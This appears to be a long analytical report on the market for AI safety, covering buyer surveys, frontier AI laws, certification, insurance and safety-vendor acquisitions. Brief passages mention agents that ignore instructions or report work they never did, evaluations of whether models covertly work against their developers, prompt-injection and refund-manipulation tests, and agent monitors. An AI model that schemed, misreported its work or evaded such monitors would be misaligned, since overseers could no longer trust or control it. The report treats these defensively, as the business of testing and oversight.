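Supporters of responsible AI often argue that it is profitable. Aaronson and Moreno (2026), for example, write that companies with stronger commitments to users' rights and welfare may gain an advantage with customers and regulators who care about safety. Surveys offer some support for this, but people tend to express much more concern than they act on.

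*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American adults who used AI assistants. The participants came from an online panel, and Zou weighted their answers to match the age and education of AI users nationally. More than 80 per cent were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18 per cent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection. About 60 per cent did not know whether their assistant's developer trained models on what they typed. Zou works for the company Profound, and the paper names no outside funder.

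Participants also made six choices in which they picked one of two imaginary subscription plans or took neither. The plans differed in price and in whether people would read the user's conversations, the developer would train on them, and answers would contain sponsored content. On average, an extra dollar a month made people about 1 percentage point less likely to choose a plan, while a promise of no human review made them 11.6 points more likely. Zou compared the two effects to estimate what the promise was worth.

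| Promise | Estimated value per month | Main reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| No human review of conversations | $11.20 | 29% |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | 16% |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | 16% |

Price was the main reason for 38 per cent of choices. People valued avoiding human review at $9.45 for tasks that were not sensitive and $15.24 for very sensitive ones, so they seem to want more protection when they have more to lose. But nobody spent any money in the experiment. The estimates also leave out the times when people chose neither plan, so they show how people compare subscriptions but not how many would buy one.

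These preferences are about privacy, and they can conflict with safety. Human review is one way a developer can find out that someone is using its model to plan a crime. A developer that made the promise customers valued most would lose some of that ability.

Zou argues that people fail to protect themselves mainly because they lack information. Participants who knew their assistant's training policy used 0.34 more protective tools, such as temporary chats, out of five. Each additional point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with using only 0.17 more tools. The analysis held concern constant, but that doesn't establish that knowing the policy causes people to use the tools. Someone who enjoys adjusting software settings might both read the policy and turn on the tools.

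People seem more willing to support safety as a public rule than to pay extra for it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 14,239 people chose between proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Giving a proposal safety as its objective made people 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose it, although the effect ranged from about 1 point in one country to 22 in another. Respondents did not have to pay for the rules. Someone can also consistently want every company to follow a safety rule and refuse to pay extra for the one company that follows it voluntarily, since a single purchase does little to make the world safer.

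### Whether a safety reputation sells models

Anthropic is the best test of whether safety can sell a model, because it is better known for safety than its main competitors and most of its revenue comes from businesses. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, put the business share at 80 per cent in June. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that "businesses value trust and reliability" and that the company had found "synergies" between its safety research and the models businesses want.

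Safety research can make a model more reliable, but a business can run its own reliability tests without knowing or caring about Anthropic's views on catastrophic risk.

Anthropic's sales are strongest for the jobs its models do best. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (December 2025) put its share of business use at 32 per cent, ahead of OpenAI at 25 per cent and Google at 20 per cent, and its share of coding at 42 per cent, but did not name the source of the figures. In Zou's survey of individual users, Claude was the main assistant for 33 per cent of coding tasks but for only 7 per cent of users overall. If a reputation for safety were the main attraction, Claude would probably be more popular for personal advice, where people reveal more about themselves.

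The company's growth fits the same explanation. Much of it comes from businesses that use Claude to write software and do office work, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. The Indian Express article reports that a group of customers who spent $100 a year earlier were spending about $900 by September 2026. A good reputation might help win customers, but a ninefold increase in their spending probably means they found the product useful. Anthropic told investors that individuals who like using Claude persuade their organisations to adopt it.

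Sales also seem to respond to changes in model quality. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026 despite its reputation for safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to unpopular Claude models and an impressive rival from OpenAI, though he also mentions seasonal demand and problems with data retention. He expected growth to recover after the better-received Opus 5.5.

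Price is a less convincing explanation for Anthropic's success than coding ability. The New Republic describes Anthropic's fees as significant, and a company that wanted the cheapest acceptable model would have other options. Price may matter more to individuals, as it did in Zou's experiment.

Zou's survey contains some evidence that people trust Claude. Among participants who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59 per cent placed Claude higher, as did 66 per cent of those who ranked both Claude and Gemini. Claude was among the three most trusted assistants for 76 per cent of its own users, but for only 41 per cent of people who knew of it and didn't use it. The equivalent figures among non-users who knew of ChatGPT and Gemini were 54 and 60 per cent. A reputation that attracts new customers ought to be visible among people who haven't tried the product, but Claude's was weaker than its rivals'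 in that group. Trust may grow with use, or people who already trust Claude may be more likely to choose it. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and it covers consumers rather than corporate buyers, who may know more about developers' safety records.

A safety record could still matter to businesses as a minimum requirement. A hospital's security team might reject any model that leaks patient data and then let the programmers pick their favourite from the rest. An AI company would need to meet the minimum to make the sale, but would earn nothing more by far exceeding it. A reputation for safety can also put customers off. Anthropic warned investors that its positions on safety might lead to a political backlash, and the US Defense Department has barred it as a supplier after a dispute over limits on the use of its models.

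A better test would be to look at purchases in which two models had similar prices and abilities but different safety records. Without such data, the most likely explanation for Anthropic's commercial success is that it sells very good coding models. Its safety work has helped sales where it made those models more dependable.

### Buying after a scandal

Some companies improve safety only after harm has become public. In late December 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began making sexualised images of real people without their consent on a large scale. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. Reports that people were using Grok to undress women in photographs had appeared in May 2025, so xAI had already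 been warned.

At first, xAI answered journalists with an automated message, "Legacy Media Lies". It then restricted image generation to paying subscribers and, after California's attorney general opened an investigation, introduced technical limits. Most of the people in the pictures were not xAI's customers, and some customers wanted images that a safer product would have refused to make. Critics pointed out that charging for the feature let xAI earn money from it.

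Character.AI, which lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, also acted late, but in this case the harm was to one of its own users. Sewell Setzer, aged 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, which then announced new safety features and later agreed to settle her case and several others. Customers had not demanded protection earlier, but for a different reason than in the Grok case. A teenager who talks to a chatbot for hours looks like a satisfied user in the company's statistics, and the parents who would have paid for protection may not know about the conversations.

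Two well-known cases don't show how common this pattern is, because companies that pay for good testing and avoid a scandal rarely make the news. But legislators have also noticed it. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) concludes that AI companies have not shown enough commitment to voluntarily confirming safety, and recommends new legislation.

Scandals are an unreliable source of income for safety companies. xAI and Character.AI both responded to scandals by changing their own products, which a company can do without an outside supplier. A frightened company is also likely to buy protection against the failure it has just read about. That can work for common harms, where preventing further cases is still worthwhile, but it is a poor way to prepare for a catastrophe that has never happened.

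### The comparison with IT security

Eric Ho compares AI safety with cybersecurity, which by common estimates takes 5 to 10 per cent of IT spending. A similar share of AI spending would make safety a very large business, even counting only one developer's customers. Anthropic had $35 billion in revenue over the 12 months to September 2026, according to Mowshowitz. If its customers had spent another 5 to 10 per cent of that amount on safety, the total would have been $1.75 billion to $3.5 billion, enough to support roughly 18 to 35 companies with Alice's total revenue.

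The comparison works reasonably well for guardrails and agent monitoring. A company that suffers a data breach bears much of the cost, whether the thief used a stolen password or tricked an AI agent. The work also grows with use, because a guardrail has nine times as much text to check when an agent handles nine times as many emails.

However, some of that spending would not be new. A security chief who moves $1 million from email filters to agent monitoring increases the revenue of AI safety companies without increasing the security budget. Security budgets also include the salaries of a company's own staff, so even if safety took 5 to 10 per cent of AI spending, outside vendors would receive only part of it.

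The comparison with cybersecurity is much less useful for tests of the models themselves. A developer needs to test a new model for dangerous abilities once, and run some further tests when it changes the model, whether a thousand businesses use it or a million. Spending on these tests could therefore stay small while AI revenue multiplied. When a developer skips a test, no individual customer suffers a loss comparable to a data breach. Even in cybersecurity, companies spend part of the money because the law requires them to protect data and report breaches, regardless of how likely they think an attack is.

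## How laws, standards and insurance create demand

Companies buy more outside safety work when they have to prove something to a regulator, a customer or an insurer. Suppose a law requires a developer to assess whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer can use its own staff, in which case no safety company earns anything. If the law also requires an independent organisation to check the assessment, the developer has to hire one. It may also pay for a practice check first, because a bad result could become public.

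Most of the AI safety laws passed so far only require developers to publish and report. These requirements create work for lawyers and compliance staff, but a safety company can count on a sale only if the law requires the developer to use an outside party.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cover almost the same companies. Their main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. All three laws concern catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in one incident, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

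SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new model, and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties, and each summary must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently comply by stating that none were involved. If its framework promises outside tests, the developer can be fined up to $1 million for skipping them, but it can withdraw the promise by publishing a new framework and a justification.

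According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of the bill required yearly third-party audits starting in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law dropped this requirement.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes similar duties, allows only 72 hours to report an incident, and doesn't require an auditor either. Enforcement begins in January 2027. An amendment cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original size, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

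Only Illinois requires developers to hire an outside auditor. From January 1, 2028, the state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires every large developer to commission a yearly independent audit. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people who understand the safety of frontier models, so an accounting firm could win the audit and hire a safety company for the technical part. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, then reports whether the developer substantially complied, where it fell short and how well its internal controls work. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

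The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, not whether its models are safe. A developer with a vague framework could pass easily. One that has promised to test whether each model can help with cyberattacks needs evidence that it ran the tests, and might buy some of that evidence from a company such as Irregular.

Some of this demand could arrive before 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm Skadden, suggests that developers consider a trial audit before the real one. But few companies are large enough to need either audit. If ten developers each paid $5 million a year for an audit, the market would be worth $50 million a year, about half of Alice's annual revenue.

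The fines are also small. Anthropic's annual revenue of $35 billion is about $4 million an hour, so the company earns the maximum fine for a first missed audit, about $1 million, in 15 minutes. A developer that cared only about the fine would skip a $5 million audit. The risk of a lawsuit from the state's attorney general is probably a stronger reason to comply, because a lawsuit would be embarrassing and could drive customers away.

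This demand also depends on politics. Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws regulating AI developers. SB 315 lets developers comply with an equivalent federal law instead, but only if that law also requires independent audits. If Congress overrode the state laws without requiring audits itself, the sales that depend on SB 315 would disappear.

### The European Code of Practice

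The European Union's AI Act sets binding duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and developers can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the code's safety chapter. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers that sign must have independent external evaluators test their models, unless they can show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code or they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

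This is closer than the Illinois audit to what evaluation companies sell, because the outsider has to examine the model itself. But the exemptions could remove much of the demand. A developer that releases a slightly improved model every three months might pay for an outside evaluation of the first and argue that the next three are similarly safe.

While experts were drafting the Code, the European think tank interface argued for a narrower rule that would let a developer go without an outside assessor only after a four-week search had failed. It argued that this would give new evaluation organisations the certainty they needed to enter the market. California's delayed audit requirement addressed the same problem differently. Legislators hesitate to require audits that nobody can carry out, and few people will start an auditing company before anyone has to buy audits. A firm date several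 years ahead gives founders something to show investors, if investors believe the legislature will keep to it.

The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $35 billion in revenue, the maximum would be just over $1 billion, about a thousand times the first fine in Illinois. A developer that breaks the Code does not automatically breach the Act, because it can try to show that it complies by other means. Even so, a fine of this size gives developers a much stronger reason to pay for an evaluation than the Illinois fine does.

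### Voluntary promises

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. It also lets each company choose its auditor and test methods, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

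The accord has already contributed to some work for outside evaluators. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to work as embedded assessors, with access to its internal models and staff. For example, Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would catch it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as linking the agreements to its commitments under the accord. But OpenAI was also under pressure from the Hugging Face hack and a new lawsuit by California, so it might have signed the agreements anyway.

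Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. According to TNW, the signatories promised outside testing only "where appropriate" and set no deadlines.

| Rule | Who is covered | Outside assessment | Date | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Disclose any use | In force January 2026 | $1m per violation |
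| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Disclose any use | Enforced from January 2027 | $1m, then $3m |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Yearly compliance audit | Audits from January 2028 | $1m, then $3m |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign | Model evaluations, with exemptions | Published July 2025 | Fines under the AI Act |
| White House Accord | Six companies | Independent auditor or evaluator | Signed September 2026 | None |
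| Paris Call | Ten companies | Testing "where appropriate" | Signed November 2026 | None |

Even a firm requirement to use an outside evaluator may not produce a sale, because some evaluators work for free. In August 2026, the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested one of Google's Gemini models without seeing its weights or letting Google see the test questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that AVERI took no payment and refuses cash from frontier developers. AVERI's director, Miles Brundage, has suggested that a pooled industry fund could support larger-scale auditing, or developers could pay for audits without choosing the auditor.

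### Certifying AI agents

Laws for frontier developers don't cover the far larger number of companies that build products on someone else's model, but customers often demand evidence of how these companies manage AI. If a company sells a customer-service agent to 200 businesses, and each sends it a different security questionnaire that takes 20 hours to answer, it will spend 4,000 hours answering them. A certificate that the customers accept could replace much of that work. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that helped develop the AIUC-1 standard, recommends certification to companies whose customers or purchasing teams are pressing them for such evidence.

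Companies can be certified under ISO 42001, an international standard from late 2023 that covers how an organisation manages AI, for example whether it keeps records and makes someone responsible for each risk. BSI, the British standards body, has since published rules for the organisations that issue these certificates. Certification under AIUC-1, the AI Underwriting Company's standard, also involves attacking the product to see what it does. A tester might pose as a customer and try to talk a voice agent into an unauthorised refund, or attempt a prompt injection.

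Schellman (2026), the first audit firm authorised to work with AIUC-1, describes how certification works. The standard covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact. The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) runs thousands of attack scenarios it derived from real incidents, and decides whether to issue the certificate. Schellman collects evidence about the applicant's practices and writes the detailed report. AIUC repeats the tests every quarter. The standard also changes every quarter, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation as an AIUC-1 auditor.

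Frequent testing matters because an agent can change overnight when its maker switches it to a new model. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend that those conclusions expire automatically when the facts behind them change. A quarterly test can catch such changes sooner than Illinois's yearly audit, although an agent could still run on an untested model for almost three months.

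The voice-AI company ElevenLabs and Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for auditors, both have AIUC-1 certificates. Schellman also assessed UiPath, which sells office automation software. These examples come from the companies' own announcements, which give customers little idea of how many applicants fail. A certificate that almost everyone obtains can still speed up sales, but doesn't help a buyer choose between two certified products.

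AIUC's certificate is evidence about a particular agent in the situations that the testers tried, not about the frontier model underneath it.

### What an insurer can price

ElevenLabs was the first company to use an insurance policy linked to AIUC-1. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) describes more than 5,000 simulated attacks, whose results gave insurers an estimate of the risk. The policy covers harm caused by voice agents, for instance when one gives a customer incorrect information. AIUC presents the AIUC-1 certificate as a condition for this kind of cover. Test results can also affect the price, because an insurer charges more when it expects to pay more in claims.

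Suppose an AI agent has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a $1 million loss. The expected loss is $20,000. If the insurer adds $10,000 for staff, claims handling and profit, the premium is $30,000. If testing and repairs halve the chance of a loss, the expected loss falls to $10,000 and the premium to $20,000. A $10,000 discount would not cover the cost of a $50,000-a-year certificate, so the company would also need it to win extra customers.

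The insurer can offer this price because it sells many policies. With 1,000 similar customers whose agents fail independently, it expects 20 claims a year and will usually receive between 11 and 29. It collects $20 million a year to pay claims, and another $10 million in reserve would cover the shortfall in nearly all bad years.

Now suppose all 1,000 agents run on the same frontier model, and once every 50 years, on average, someone finds an attack that makes them all fail at once. The average loss is still $20 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion when an attack happens. It needs a reserve of about that size from the start, because the attack could come in the first year. If investors want 8 per cent a year on top of what the reserve earns in safe bonds, this adds $80 million to the insurer's annual costs, or $80,000 per policy. The premium rises from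 $30,000 to $110,000, even though the average customer is no more likely to suffer a loss. This is a realistic problem for AI insurance because many companies build on models from the same few developers.

Rare disasters are hard to price even when they affect only one customer. If a developer has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss, the expected annual loss is $100 million, but if the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $1 million. Ten years without a disaster would barely help an insurer decide between these estimates, because even the more dangerous developer has a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten years safely. Simulated attacks can show how often a voice agent invents a refund policy, but not how often a model will help someone start an epidemic.

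An AI developer may not want full cover for a catastrophe, since it cannot lose more than its own assets. Insurers can keep the risk manageable by limiting how much each policy pays, but then the public bears most of the cost of a catastrophe. Insurance is therefore more likely to create demand for tests of small, frequent failures than for tests of catastrophic ones.

Linking insurance to testing works best when the tester pays for its mistakes. AIUC says "leading insurers" offer the ElevenLabs cover. If those insurers carry all the risk, AIUC would not pay the claim when a certified agent fails, though it could lose its reputation and future business.

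### Exclusions and specialist insurers

A general liability policy written before ChatGPT may not mention AI. If a company's chatbot gives a customer disastrous advice, the insurer might have to pay for a risk it never priced, or the insurer and the company might go to court over what the policy covers. Some insurers want to exclude AI from these policies. The American insurer W. R. Berkley, for example, has drafted an exclusion for any actual or alleged use of AI. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to quickly approve or reject insurers' requests for exclusions, because companies need to know whether they are covered.

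Exclusions can create customers for specialist insurers. A business whose ordinary policy no longer covers its AI agent can stop using the agent, accept the risk itself or buy separate insurance. A specialist insurer will want evidence about the agent before it sets a price. Armilla, a Canadian competitor of AIUC, offers cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Its policy can pay when a model performs much worse than it did in the original assessment, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95 per cent to 85 per cent and the drop causes losses.

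An insurer can measure a model's performance against its own past results. This suits a product that gradually gets worse, but is less useful for a flaw that nobody noticed in the original test. A business that buys cover from either company still has to read the exclusions in its new policy.

Brundage and colleagues also recommend that governments buy from frontier developers only if the developers have insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. This could create demand without a new safety law, because a developer that wanted a government contract would first have to satisfy an insurer.

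### Paperwork and safety

Critics of compliance spending argue that companies buy whatever satisfies the rule, which may be just well-organised documents. Some vendors already use documentation as a selling point. Airia (2026), which sells AI management software, tells businesses not directly covered by SB 315 that the law's requirements will reach them through contracts, and that they need software to produce "audit-ready documentation automatically". Good records can help a company find out why an agent failed. But if software can generate all the evidence an auditor wants without anyone testing the product, the audit provides very little information about safety.

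In September 2013, assessors certified that the American retailer Target met the payment-card industry's security standard. About two months later, hackers began stealing the details of some 40 million cards from its shops. The breach shows that certification doesn't guarantee security, although the standard may have prevented other thefts.

Brundage and colleagues support audits but share the worry that they could become a "checkbox exercise". They propose a body to inspect auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. They also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how deeply an auditor has looked. The lowest level matches the best of current practice, and the highest would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the developer, which nobody yet knows how to do. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could supply these audits, including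 AIUC and Apollo Research, so they have a commercial interest in the demand as well as relevant experience.

Documents can improve safety when someone can use them to catch a false claim. SB 315 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer publishes the level of danger at which it will delay a release and then releases a model that exceeds that level, the auditor can report the breach and the attorney general can sue. Without a published threshold, the developer could decide that the level of danger was acceptable.

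Cyber insurance provides more encouraging evidence. After losses from ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) rose sharply around 2020, many insurers began refusing to cover companies that didn't use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Companies had to adopt it to get the insurance. The insurers knew which protection to demand because they were paying for the break-ins.

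AI insurers could learn in the same way from common failures, such as leaked records and invented refunds. After a few hundred claims, they would know which tests predict losses and could drop the others. They will have no such claims data for catastrophes, so an auditor has to rely on expert judgement to assess whether a developer's precautions against them work.

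## How safety companies compete with developers and security vendors

A business can buy protection for its AI agents from a safety company, but the model developer and security vendor it already pays now offer AI safeguards too. Developers build them into their products, usually at no separate charge, and security vendors add them to existing contracts. A small safety company has to offer something that neither supplies, and many have sold themselves to a developer or a security vendor.

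### Safeguards that come with the model

Developers compete most directly with safety companies over coding agents, which write and run software on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's Claude Code has an "auto mode" that decides whether to allow the agent's next action, and OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature called auto-review. Both developers have also released tools that look for weaknesses in a customer's software. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* treats these releases as part of a wider commercial competition to secure AI agents.

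A developer can afford to give away a safeguard for its AI agent because it earns more when customers use the agent more. Suppose a coding agent brings in $1 billion a year, and an automatic reviewer costs $20 million a year to build and run. If customers use the agent 5 per cent more because the reviewer makes them feel safer, revenue rises by $50 million. After paying $25 million for the extra computing and $20 million for the reviewer, the developer still gains $5 million without charging for the reviewer. A start-up with the same costs would have to collect at least $20 million from customers who can get something similar for free.

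Developers can also adapt a safeguard to a new model before its release, using the model's internals if necessary, while a start-up usually gets access only when everyone else does. Customers don't have to install anything extra to use the developer's safeguard.

However, a developer mainly protects its own product. A bank whose programmers use both Claude Code and Codex gets two safeguards with different settings and two records of what the agents did. A developer may also choose a more permissive setting than the bank would, because customers may switch to a rival if frequent interruptions make the agent seem slow.

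### Protection added to an existing contract

Security vendors have a different advantage in that the customer's security team already uses their software. In *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, published in autumn 2025, Forrester, a market-research firm that advises security chiefs, told them that AI protection was coming to the platforms they already had, so they wouldn't need to assemble it from separate products. This was bad news for anyone selling a separate product.

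Suppose a start-up charges $100,000 a year to monitor a company's agents. Before the company can use the product, its staff spend 400 hours checking the start-up's security, negotiating a contract and connecting the software. At $100 an hour, that adds $40,000 to the first year's cost. If the company's existing security vendor offers a similar product for $60,000 with almost no extra work, the start-up's product has to be worth about $80,000 more in that first year.

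A security vendor might include agent monitoring for free. If a customer pays the vendor $2 million a year for other services, and free monitoring raises the chance of renewal from 90 to 93 per cent, the monitoring is worth an average of $60,000 a year to the vendor.

Until recently, a start-up could argue that security vendors only understood attackers. An agent can have a valid password and use only approved tools, yet still ignore its instructions or report work it never did, and conventional security software isn't designed to detect this. *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) describes how CrowdStrike, a large American security vendor, is trying to close this gap. It is buying two start-ups that test and monitor agents, and has introduced a switch that lets a customer stop any agent. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, called safety "the bigger opportunity"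 compared with keeping attackers out. He also argued that companies will use more agents if they are certain they can stop them, which is the same reason developers give safeguards away.

Security vendors do have weaknesses. They generally don't train frontier models or study how those models behave before release, and Forrester warned that they would need time to integrate the products they had bought. A start-up can sell to customers who don't want to wait, or sell through a larger company, as Gray Swan does through Snowflake. Apollo Research launched its monitoring product, Watcher, with the networking company Tailscale. Such a partnership lets a start-up reach customers without being acquired, although the larger partner can later replace the start-up.

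### Watcher and the built-in reviewers

Watcher competes with both the developers and the security vendors. A customer installs it alongside a coding agent, and it blocks dangerous actions, such as publishing private code, while letting routine work continue. It also gives the customer a history of what agents have done across the organisation. According to Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve*, the product currently works with Claude Code and Codex, and teams can run it on their own systems.

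Unlike auto mode and auto-review, Watcher covers agents from more than one developer. The bank in the earlier example could set one rule against publishing private code, apply it to both agents and give its auditors a single record. If it later moved from Codex to Claude Code, it would keep its rules and records. This advantage is worth very little to a company that uses only Claude Code.

Watcher is also independent in a narrow sense, since Apollo doesn't sell the agent that Watcher evaluates and loses nothing if Watcher reports problems with it. But Apollo does other work for developers, including inside OpenAI.

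Specialist research is a stronger selling point against security vendors than against developers. Apollo built Watcher using its research on tens of thousands of real coding-agent sessions and more than 40 kinds of failure. A traditional security vendor would need time to collect comparable data. Anthropic and OpenAI probably see far more sessions than Apollo, but mainly from their own agents. Apollo can compare failures across different developers' agents if enough customers share their records. In *Apollo's product vision* (January 2026), Apollo Research asked organisations with large numbers of agent records to work with it, which suggests that its product depends heavily on access to those records.

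Early access to frontier models could also help safety companies. A company that tests a model before release may learn about a new kind of failure months before a security vendor does. But it may not be allowed to use that knowledge in a product, because the developer is unlikely to want details of an unreleased model in software that its rivals' customers use.

The self-serve version of Watcher is free, so individual programmers don't have to pay Apollo for something they could get from a developer. But Watcher checks the agent's actions in Apollo's cloud, so every use costs Apollo money. Revenue will probably come from larger companies that want to run the product themselves or need help managing it. Free users can still be valuable, because a programmer who likes the product may recommend it to an employer, as happened with Claude.

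Watcher also has to avoid annoying the people it protects. Apollo cites a 2025 survey by Snyk, another security company, in which 80 per cent of programmers admitted bypassing their employer's rules on the security of AI-written code. Snyk benefits from alarming figures because it sells products for this problem. Still, a safeguard doesn't work if programmers switch it off, which favours the developers' built-in features because they require the least effort.

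Apollo has even helped to improve its free competitors. During 2026 it tested Anthropic's auto mode and then OpenAI's auto-review in pilot projects, and it is working with OpenAI to fix the vulnerabilities it found in auto-review. Each fix gives customers less reason to install Watcher, but it probably does more for safety than an extra Watcher customer would, because many more people use the built-in features. In October, Apollo announced that it would move away from this kind of outside testing and concentrate on evaluations inside developers. Developers would pay for that work even if no business bought Watcher, so Apollo does not depend entirely on winning this competition.

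### What Goodfire's customers get

Goodfire has less direct competition because it sells to organisations that train or adapt their own models. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes Silico, a workspace where a customer's researchers can examine what drives a model's predictions, diagnose faults and correct its behaviour. Silico is available by request to early customers.

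For example, a medical company might train a model that appears to recognise a disease from patients' scans. The model could instead be recognising the type of scanner, because one hospital treated most of the sick patients. An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal this if the test scans came from the same hospitals. Silico is meant to show which patterns inside the model drive its predictions, so the company can find the problem before a new hospital starts using the model.

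Developers and security vendors don't normally help customers examine a model's internals. A business that rents Claude or GPT gets the model's answers but not its weights, so it can't examine the internals even with Goodfire's tools. Security vendors mostly monitor a model's inputs and outputs. Interpretability researchers at frontier developers work mainly on their employer's models.

The healthcare company Prima Mente was one of Goodfire's first customers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Goodfire reported that it halved a model's hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) in one project. The figure would be more useful if Goodfire had also shown how much of the improvement a customer could have achieved with ordinary training.

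Frontier developers are Goodfire's largest potential customers, but they are also the most able to do without it because they can hire their own interpretability teams. Goodfire can work with competing developers, which a team employed by one of them can't easily do. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, based on an interview with Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, argues that independent research across many laboratories and types of model speeds up progress. A method that works on a language model might also explain a model of human cells, but a team employed by one developer may never get to try it.

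### Why large companies buy small ones

According to Forrester, eight security vendors spent more than $2 billion on AI security start-ups in the 18 months to autumn 2025. The table shows the four best-known of those purchases and three from 2026. CrowdStrike did not disclose what it was paying for Fiddler and Dreadnode, so those prices come from a Wall Street Journal report that Otto cites. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) gives no price for Promptfoo because neither company had disclosed one.

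| Announced | Company | Buyer | Price | Source for price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Robust Intelligence | Cisco | About $500m (estimate) | Forrester |
| April 2025 | Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | $650m (reported) | Forrester |
| September 2025 | CalypsoAI | F5 | $180m | Forrester |
| September 2025 | Lakera | Check Point | About $300m (reported) | Forrester |
| March 2026 | Promptfoo | OpenAI | Not disclosed | Bloomberg |
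| November 2026 | Fiddler | CrowdStrike | $400m (reported) | Otto |
| November 2026 | Dreadnode | CrowdStrike | $95m (reported) | Otto |

Most of these start-ups sold AI security, and few did much research on catastrophic risks. For example, Lakera and CalypsoAI made guardrails, and Robust Intelligence checked models for faults before businesses used them.

Buying a start-up is often quicker than building the same product. Forrester found that vendors wanted products that large companies had already begun to use and experts who were hard to find. They also feared being the only major vendor with nothing to offer on AI. The terms of CrowdStrike's deals fit the idea that it was partly buying expertise. It will pay mostly in cash but hand over some shares gradually, as the sellers meet certain conditions, which gives key staff a reason to stay.

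Of CrowdStrike's two purchases, Dreadnode tests agents for weaknesses before a company starts using them, while Fiddler can also monitor them afterwards and explain what went wrong. Deutscher (2026) reports in *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* that CrowdStrike's existing agent-protection product will use Dreadnode's findings to recommend improvements. Fiddler will become a new product on the same platform. A customer could then get testing, monitoring and an emergency stop from one supplier. In 2025, CrowdStrike bought another AI security company, Pangea, for $260 million.

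For founders, the decision to sell depends on how likely the company is to succeed on its own. Suppose a start-up can sell today for $300 million. If it stays independent, it has a 20 per cent chance of becoming worth $2 billion and will otherwise be worth $50 million. The average is $440 million, so it should probably refuse the offer. If two large security vendors then add similar products to their contracts and the chance of success falls to 10 per cent, the average drops to $245 million and selling looks better.

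Each purchase can therefore lead to others. When Check Point bought Lakera, other guardrail companies gained a competitor with a large sales force, and other vendors had one fewer company to buy. This may also partly explain why New Market Pitch found no new investment in stand-alone guardrail companies in early 2026. Forrester adds that founders faced cautious security budgets and rules about foreign technology that differed by country, both of which a large company can handle more easily.

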